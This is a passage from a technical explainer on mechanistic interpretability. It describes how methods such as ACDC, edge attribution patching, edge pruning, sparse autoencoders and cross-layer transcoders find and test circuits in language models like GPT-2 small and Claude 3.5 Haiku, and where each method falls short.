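Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the model wider improved both, but Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. They don't expect the method to produce a competitive model.

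They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense model that was already trained. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

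Follow-up work in 2026 has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits in the OpenAI coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small, readable circuits from sparse models can misrepresent what the model computes. A circuit made of a few clear weights therefore still needs a causal test.

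### Using weights to choose experiments

Weights are most useful for deciding which connections to test. A researcher can calculate the query, key and value scores for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, 28,512 numbers in all, without running the model, whereas exhaustive path patching takes millions of runs. Calculating the scores also requires no counterfactual, so they can reveal an edge that patching with a particular counterfactual would miss, such as the one from the previous-token head to the induction heads' keys in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues.

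Merullo and colleagues tried this kind of search in *Talking Heads*. Starting from one term of S-inhibition head 7.9, they used the weights to recover much of the known circuit for names. They then looked for other heads that might feed name mover 9.9 and found a particularly strong connection in the weights from head 8.3, which earlier work had not linked to copying. But deleting the relevant term of head 8.3 changed the name mover's preference for "Mary" by less than 0.01, so the model makes almost no use of this connection in these sentences.

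The researchers looked for the connection's purpose in ordinary text. Head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. After "I see the pork. I am eating", it attends strongly to "pork", but much less if the last word is "drinking". This suggested that the head might direct the name mover towards relevant words. When the researchers artificially added the head's signal to the stream, the name mover's attention shifted slightly in the expected direction on average, but the results varied between examples. They did not determine what the connection does.

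## How are the connections of a whole model searched automatically?

Researchers can use weights to choose which connections to test, but they still have to test them, and a whole model has too many to work through by hand. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting its attention heads, MLP layers, embedding and logits, and 32,491 edges between them. Path patching takes one run per edge for every pair of prompts. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues reported in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) that CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820 edges, about 120 times as many. Each run also takes roughly 100 times as much computation because the model is that much larger, so testing every edge would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small.

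Testing every edge individually would miss edges that matter only in combination. To be certain of finding the best circuit, a researcher would have to compare whole subgraphs, and GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ of them. The main automatic methods instead use different shortcuts to find a small set of edges that keeps the model's output roughly the same when every other edge carries its value from a counterfactual prompt.

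### Deleting edges one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues described circuit research as three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a way to measure it, and then choose what to treat as nodes. Third, they patch the model repeatedly to remove the connections that don't matter. Their 2023 algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the third step.

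ACDC starts with the full graph and works backward from the output:

1. Take the next node, beginning with the logits.
2. Choose one edge into that node and replace the value it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from those of the intact model.
4. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
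5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

The usual distance is the KL divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A deleted edge keeps its counterfactual value for the rest of the search, so ACDC tests each edge in a model that earlier deletions have already changed. Once ACDC has cut every edge leaving a head, nothing that enters the head can affect the output, so ACDC deletes all its incoming edges too. The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so thousands of deletions that each fall just below τ can add up to a large error.

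The order of the tests can decide which edges survive. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

When a and b are both 1, y is 1. Setting a to 0 leaves y at 1, so ACDC deletes the edge from a. Setting b to 0 as well then lowers y to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept the edge from a instead. Order also mattered in a trained two-layer transformer that continues repeated text, where the search gave better results when it tested the heads within a layer in increasing numerical order.

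### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

ACDC's clearest success was on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in their circuit. But that circuit has 262 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used for comparison, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

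They also ran ACDC on 50 sentences about two names, like the one about Mary and John. To save time, they didn't separate the heads' query, key and value inputs, and the run took 8 minutes on one GPU. With τ at 0.0575, it found nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. (Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves on whether it found the previous-token heads.)

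Lowering τ to 0.00398 brought in the negative name movers, but the graph grew to 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When the search used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold, because deleting an edge from one of these heads raises the logit difference, which that version of the search counts as an improvement.

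To judge the search over a range of thresholds, Conmy and colleagues calculated how well it separated the edges of a published circuit from all the others. Perfect separation scores 1, and random separation scores about 0.5. Using KL divergence as its measure, ACDC scored 0.869 on the names task and 0.853 on the years task. Using each task's own measure, it scored 0.589 and 0.461. The 68-edge graph for the years task came from a run with that task's own measure, so a search can do well at one threshold and badly over the whole range.

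However, the published circuits are an uncertain standard. Wang and colleagues had mostly tested connections between groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues replaced each of these connections with edges from every head in the first group to every head in the second, then added the MLP layers, which gave a reference circuit of 1,041 edges. An algorithm could therefore score lower for leaving out edges that nobody had tested individually.

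A program called Tracr turns short pieces of code into transformer weights, so the correct graph is known in advance. ACDC recovered the graphs of two such networks perfectly when it replaced the values on edges with zeros. It did poorly when it used values from other inputs, which are usually preferred because they are more realistic.

Conmy and colleagues also searched a network whose weights they had scrambled, which could no longer continue repeated text. As expected, every method they tested matched the trained model's predictions more closely when searching the trained model than when searching the scrambled one. But two methods that select whole components instead of edges could partly fit even the scrambled network when they replaced removed activations with zeros, so such methods may return a circuit where none exists.

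### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC is slow because each edge needs its own run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes when a value inside the model changes slightly. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from sender u to receiver v the score

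(u's counterfactual output − u's reference output) · (gradient of the metric at v's input).

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The score is the effect that patching the edge would have if the metric changed at a constant rate from the reference value to the counterfactual one.

The receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs. A small change to any term has the same effect as an equal change to the sum, so the same gradient applies to every edge into that receiver. A single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients at all receivers. This backward pass and one forward pass on each of the two prompts are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts and kept the edges with the largest absolute values.

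The estimate is exact for the two-layer network used earlier to explain path patching, where f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = 3z. The reference input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. Path patching the edge from f₀ to f₁ lowered the output by 6. For the same edge, f₀'s output changes from 2 to 0 and the gradient at f₁'s input is 3, so the score is (0 − 2) × 3 = −6.

Now let f₁(z) = min(z, 2), so that the second layer's output stops increasing once its input reaches 2. On the reference input, the layer receives 3 and returns 2. With the edge patched, it receives 1 and returns 1, so the true effect is −1. But the function is flat at 3, so the gradient is 0 and the score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and EAP would discard the edge despite its effect.

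The estimate can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The scores were weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. Some of the worst errors were on edges from the embeddings, where the effect levelled off as the value moved towards the counterfactual.

On two of three tasks, EAP nevertheless separated the edges of published circuits from other edges better than ACDC did. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone. They overstated how much more computation ACDC needs, though. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as they claimed.

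### Repairing the flat gradient

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses the flat-gradient problem with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and reference inputs. Because words can't be blended, the researchers run the model on mixtures of the two prompts' embeddings. They usually use five steps, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP.

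In the network with the flat second layer, the five steps give these values:

| Blended input | Input to f₁ | Gradient at f₁'s input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.6, so the new score is (0 − 2) × 0.6 = −1.2. The edge is visible again, although the true effect is −1. Using more steps would not remove the error, and the score would settle at about −1.33, because blending the whole input changes both f₀'s output and the direct contribution of x to f₁.

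Blending only f₀'s output while x stays at 1 would give exactly −1. A related method works in this way, but it has to treat the layers separately, so its cost grows with the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues found that it produced circuits of about the same quality as theirs. An even simpler alternative, which averages the gradients at just the two endpoints, also did well, and the five-step method beat it on only one of six tasks. (In the example, the endpoint average happens to give exactly −1.)

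Blending also lets the new method use KL divergence. When the model is intact, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. On blended inputs, the gradient is generally not zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods by faithfulness instead of overlap with published circuits. They scaled faithfulness so that 0 is the model's performance on counterfactual prompts and 1 is its normal performance. On sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the next verb has to be plural, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP missed an edge essential for the task, the one from the embedding to the first MLP layer. Integrated gradients gave this edge a high score and avoided the failure.

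The results on the names task were less encouraging. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while a circuit found by actually patching each edge quickly passed 0.8. Overlap with a hand-traced circuit is also a poor test, since the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-traced circuit's nodes on this task had a faithfulness of 0.

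When the researchers simply kept the highest-scoring edges, some led to heads with no route to the output. They got more faithful circuits from the same scores by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge whose receiver was already in the circuit.

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, a 2026 paper, proposes a second-order correction to make the estimates more accurate. The simplest such correction adds a term for the curvature of the metric at the reference input. This helps when the metric bends gradually, but not in the example above, where the curvature at the reference input is also zero.

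### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, adjusts all the edges at the same time. ACDC instead permanently keeps or removes one edge before moving to the next, and EAP scores each edge as if the rest of the model were intact.

It gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1 and changes the receiver's input to

sum over senders of [z × reference output + (1 − z) × counterfactual output].

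An edge with z = 1 works normally, and an edge with z = 0 carries only the counterfactual value. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the z values to keep the KL divergence from the intact model low, while a penalty pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target. Random noise during training, followed by clipping to the range from 0 to 1, encourages z values of 0 or 1. At the end, the researchers round every z to 0 or 1.

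In practice, the edge values alone didn't make the graph small enough, so the researchers added a second set of values, each of which can switch off all the edges leaving one node. This removes unimportant components quickly.

Because the edges change together, the method can respond to combinations. In the earlier case where either a or b is enough, the output suffers if both values of z fall, which favours keeping at least one edge. But the penalty favours removing the other. The result would be enough to produce the behaviour but would leave out the model's second route.

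Each receiver now gets its own mixture of values, so the software can't keep a single running sum. It has to store every sender's output separately, which takes a lot of memory.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods in 2024 on sentences that mention two names, built from 30 templates. They measured the results on sentences that the search hadn't used. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 1,100. The table shows the KL divergence, where lower is better, and the running time on one H100 GPU.

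| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than chance. The time for edge pruning hardly changes because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. The comparison doesn't include EAP with integrated gradients. On simpler tasks, such as the same sentences with only one template, the three methods' results were much closer.

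Edge pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, where the task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With only an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. With three worked examples added, a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

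A graph with over 1,000 edges is still hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted one small part, in which head 8.16 attends from an operator such as "and" to the token before it, and head 10.24 attends from the next operand back to the operator. They suggest the two heads together compute the expression's value, but hadn't yet tested this by intervention.

### Separating positions and skipping heads

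The graphs described so far represent each head with a single node for all words of the prompt, which can merge separate functions. In the model that completes Python documentation, head 1.4 does two jobs at two positions, and ACDC's output couldn't distinguish them. Averaging over positions can also hide an edge that helps at one word and hurts at another.

Giving each position its own nodes solves this but makes the graph much larger. For a 15-token sentence, GPT-2 small would have nearly half a million edges between components, not counting the links inside heads that carry information between positions. Positions also have to match across prompts. Conmy and colleagues could separate positions in sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" because every prompt followed the same pattern.

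*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* extends edge attribution patching to separate positions even when the prompts have different lengths. It uses a schema that divides each prompt into spans whose meanings are similar across prompts. A large language model can write and apply the schema, so the whole search can run automatically. For the sentences about Mary and John, the spans might be the first name, the second name and the repeated name. The search can then combine scores for the repeated name across prompts, wherever it occurs. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues report that the resulting circuits balance size and faithfulness better than earlier ones. However, a poor schema could merge positions that the model treats differently.

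Another way to reduce the work is to exclude most of the heads before testing any connections. *APP* (accelerated path patching, November 2025) ranks the heads by how specifically they respond to the task, comparing reference and counterfactual prompts. Removing the low-ranked heads cuts the search space by 56% on average. The resulting circuits are still too large to count as minimal, so APP then runs ordinary path patching on the remaining heads.

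The reported saving is between 59.63% and 93.27%, compared with path patching in the full model. This is consistent with a simple estimate. If 44% of the heads remain, about 19% of the pairs of heads remain, so the number of tests falls by about 81%. The final circuits overlap substantially with those from ordinary path patching and perform similarly.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

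The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 are hard to combine because they used different prompts, counterfactuals and measures, and mostly a single small model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). It fixes the counterfactual for every prompt and keeps part of the data private. For the names task, the private part uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

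The benchmark has four tasks: sentences about two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A circuit for a task means little if the model can't do the task, so the researchers first measured each model's accuracy:

| Model | Names | Colours | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
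| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 small, the subject of most earlier comparisons, is suitable only for the names task. The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to implement a known circuit for that task, so they could check individual edges against that circuit.

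For the other models, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

Mueller and colleagues then summarise the curve of f against size with two areas. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is smaller for circuits that behave like the model, including in ways that hurt performance.

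The two measures can disagree. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers, its logit difference may be higher than the model's. Suppose the circuit's is 4, the full model's is 3.5 and the fully ablated model's is 0. Then f is about 1.14. The extra 0.14 counts as a benefit under the first measure and as an error under the second. Before the benchmark, researchers often searched for components with any effect but judged the resulting circuits only by performance.

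Both measures give little weight to very small circuits. The areas cover every size from 0% to 100% of the edges, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only about 5% of the range. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, a size people are more likely to understand. A method could therefore score well overall without being the best choice for finding a readable graph.

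Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods, which include EAP, and methods that learn a mask performed best at finding circuits. A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that two strategies were particularly effective, combining the results of several methods and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Their success suggests that the scores from a single search contain a lot of noise.

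*CircuitKIT*, a software library released in July 2026, puts thirteen search algorithms into a common format so that researchers can compare them on their own datasets. It also provides six ways to evaluate the resulting circuits, along with matched baselines.

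## What changes when the nodes are features instead of heads?

The searches described so far mostly use attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, which is convenient because the architecture already separates them. But a single head can serve several unrelated purposes, so an edge between two heads doesn't show what passes along it. In sentences about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads mainly send the name movers a position, but they may send something else on other prompts.

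Single neurons are smaller than heads but have the same problem, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers have therefore trained auxiliary networks to recover the concepts as separate features, and have drawn graphs with those features as nodes. Each node then has a rough meaning, and an edge can run from a "Texas" feature to a "say Austin" feature.

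### Sparse autoencoders and the first feature graphs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's activation on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is what the features don't capture. The autoencoder has far more features than x has dimensions, and researchers train it to keep ε small while leaving nearly all the activations at zero. People label each feature by reading texts that activate it. The nodes depend partly on the training run. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list features that change with the random seed among the method's failure modes, along with duplicate features and features that split one concept too finely.

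In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs of this kind for Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, with 64 features per dimension. Each node was either one feature's activation or an error term ε, the part of an activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. They kept the error terms because these accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

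The team scored nodes with integrated gradients, using pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and a metric that compares "is" with "are". They scored edges with a similar linear approximation, averaged the scores over many pairs, and kept the nodes and edges that scored above set thresholds.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favors the features, because their graph also includes error terms, and each error term is a whole vector that can carry much more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues point this out, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance. The graph they examined in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness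 of only 0.21. It contained two routes. On one, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural promote matching verbs in general. On the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help move information about the subject's number to the end of the clause.

The researchers also used features to repair a classifier. They trained it to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read the labels of the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to identifying professions. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. For the group the classifier handled worst, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Removing neurons instead of features raised accuracy on profession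 to only 75.5%.

These results are good evidence that features are useful units. They don't test the arrows, because both the faithfulness test and the repair removed only nodes.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes what an MLP layer's output contains, not how the layer computed it. An early feature still influences a later one through the layer's nonlinear function, so the strength of that influence depends on everything else the layer receives. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features in between. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads, and a decoder vector, which determines what it writes. The dot product of one feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector gives a fixed weight between the two features, like the virtual weights between heads.

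Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x₃ is the stream at layer 3, the features there have activations

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃),

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

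where E₃ holds the encoder vectors and D₁₃ the decoder vectors from layer 1 to layer 3. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest version for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

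Graphs are shorter with a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature can write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, and the average route from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read but possibly less accurate. In the longer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features go on to reinforce each other. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph hides it.

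### Building the graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues construct and test it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its layer-normalisation scales and the active features.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's prediction. Add the difference between the prediction and the true output back in as a fixed vector, which becomes an *error node*.
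3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values. The heads still carry information between tokens, but only by fixed linear operations.
4. Calculate each edge as the sender's activation multiplied by the linear weight from sender to receiver. The weight adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads that don't pass through another feature.
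5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and compare the results with the graph.

The prompt's tokens and the possible answers are also nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

In an invented example, two features, P and Q, have activations of 4 and 2. Both feed a third feature, R, whose threshold is 1.5, and P also feeds the answer's logit directly.

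| Edge | Sender's activation | Weight | Value of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to R | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Q to R | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node to R | – | – | 0.5 |
| R to logit | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| P to logit | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

R receives 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 2 and the logit is 3 + 1 = 4. The edges account for every value exactly, which is the advantage of making the connections linear.

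They don't reliably predict what happens after a change. If P falls from 4 to 2, its two edges halve. R's input is then 1, which is below its threshold, so R switches off and the logit falls to 0.5. Simple proportions would have predicted that R falls to 1 and the logit to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

To decide what to prune, the researchers express each edge as a share of its receiver's total input, ignoring signs. P supplies 2/3 of R's input, and Q and the error node supply 1/6 each. R supplies 3/4 of the logit's input, and P supplies 1/4. The researchers then multiply the shares along each route to the logit and add up the routes, so P's influence on the answer is 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3) = 3/4. Q and the error node each have an influence of 1/8. Q's influence counts as positive even though Q reduces R's activation.

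Pruning is essential because a full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges. On one prompt about an acronym, light pruning kept 236 nodes, the default kept 55, and heavier pruning kept 27. A score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. Most published diagrams show these groups.

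The step that takes the most compute is training the transcoder, which has to be done before any graph can be made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. *circuit-tracer*, an open library, computes the graphs and runs the interventions for models that already have transcoders.

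### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state or has memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". Both branches feed "say Austin". Direct edges also connect "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

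In the original model, the researchers then set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

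For a stricter test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the active "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce these answers, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

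Other tests only partly matched expectations. For 36 + 59, the graph has one set of routes for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should then give 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The tests gave stronger support for the separation of the two sets of routes, because suppressing the last-digit features left the features for approximate size mostly intact.

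These interventions are weaker tests of single edges than they seem. With attention frozen, one feature's effect on the next depends on the same linear weights the researchers used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes agreement on a direct edge nearly automatic, and certain for some choices of layer. The next step can still fail, since weakening "Texas" might fail to weaken "say Austin" or to change the answer. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Path patching, by contrast, measures a single edge's effect on the original model's output.

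### One prompt in a substitute model

The edges describe a substitute for the original model. To test how well it matches the original, Ameisen and colleagues first ran it without error nodes or frozen attention, so that mistakes in early layers could affect later ones. To exclude trivial cases, they used prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

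The version of the model used to build the graphs always gives the original's exact output, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. A more useful measure is the share of influence on the answer that begins with the prompt's tokens instead of error nodes. In the invented example, this share is 7/8 if P and Q depend only on the prompt. In one published graph, for the word "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via", it is 0.61. The remaining 0.39 began in error nodes or, if the score was taken after pruning, partly in features that pruning had removed. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score was 0.37.

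Error nodes can also hide the cause of a model's behavior. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the two models respond to changes. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but differed considerably more over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about short routes than long ones.

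Restricting the graph to one prompt helps by leaving out inactive features, and with them many interference weights. But an inactive feature can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves these features out because they are off, even though the model answers partly because they are off. The researchers found them by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin.

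The graph can also change a lot between prompts that seem equivalent. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the language-independent parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found several "say 'during'" features, each active on only some of the prompts, but no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore share few nodes even if the model is doing much the same thing, and grouping features by hand partly hides this.

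Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Why did the head look there?

An attribution graph includes what an attention head copies through its values, but it leaves out how features affect the head's queries and keys, because attention is frozen.

The loss is easy to see in repeated text. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it chose that word. The classic explanation depends on the edge from a previous-token head to an induction head's key, but an attribution graph has no edges into keys or queries. The circuit for Mary and John would also lose its central connection, because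 the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku picked option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the question but omitted the step where the model recognised 1945 as correct. In the prompts about opposites, the features for "opposite" affect the change from "small" to "large" mainly by redirecting attention, so the graph also lacks an edge for that effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that these omissions made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

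### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score, before the softmax, is the product of a query and a key. If features f₁v₁, f₂v₂ and so on make up the stream at the query's position, and g₁u₁, g₂u₂ and so on make it up at the key's position, then

score = sum over all pairs of fᵢgⱼ(vᵢᵀW_QK uⱼ),

plus terms for the constants and errors. A query feature active at 2 and a key feature active at 3, with a weight of 0.5 between them, add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head.

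In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) described this decomposition for a 1.2-million-parameter transformer they had trained to make legal moves in the board game Othello. They still treated attention as constant when tracing what the heads copied.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) combined the two calculations for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each edge between tokens, it calculated how much each head contributed, then split those heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The first calculation was impractical with transcoders because the number of chains of heads that can connect two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore returned to sparse autoencoders,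 one for the residual stream at each layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear.

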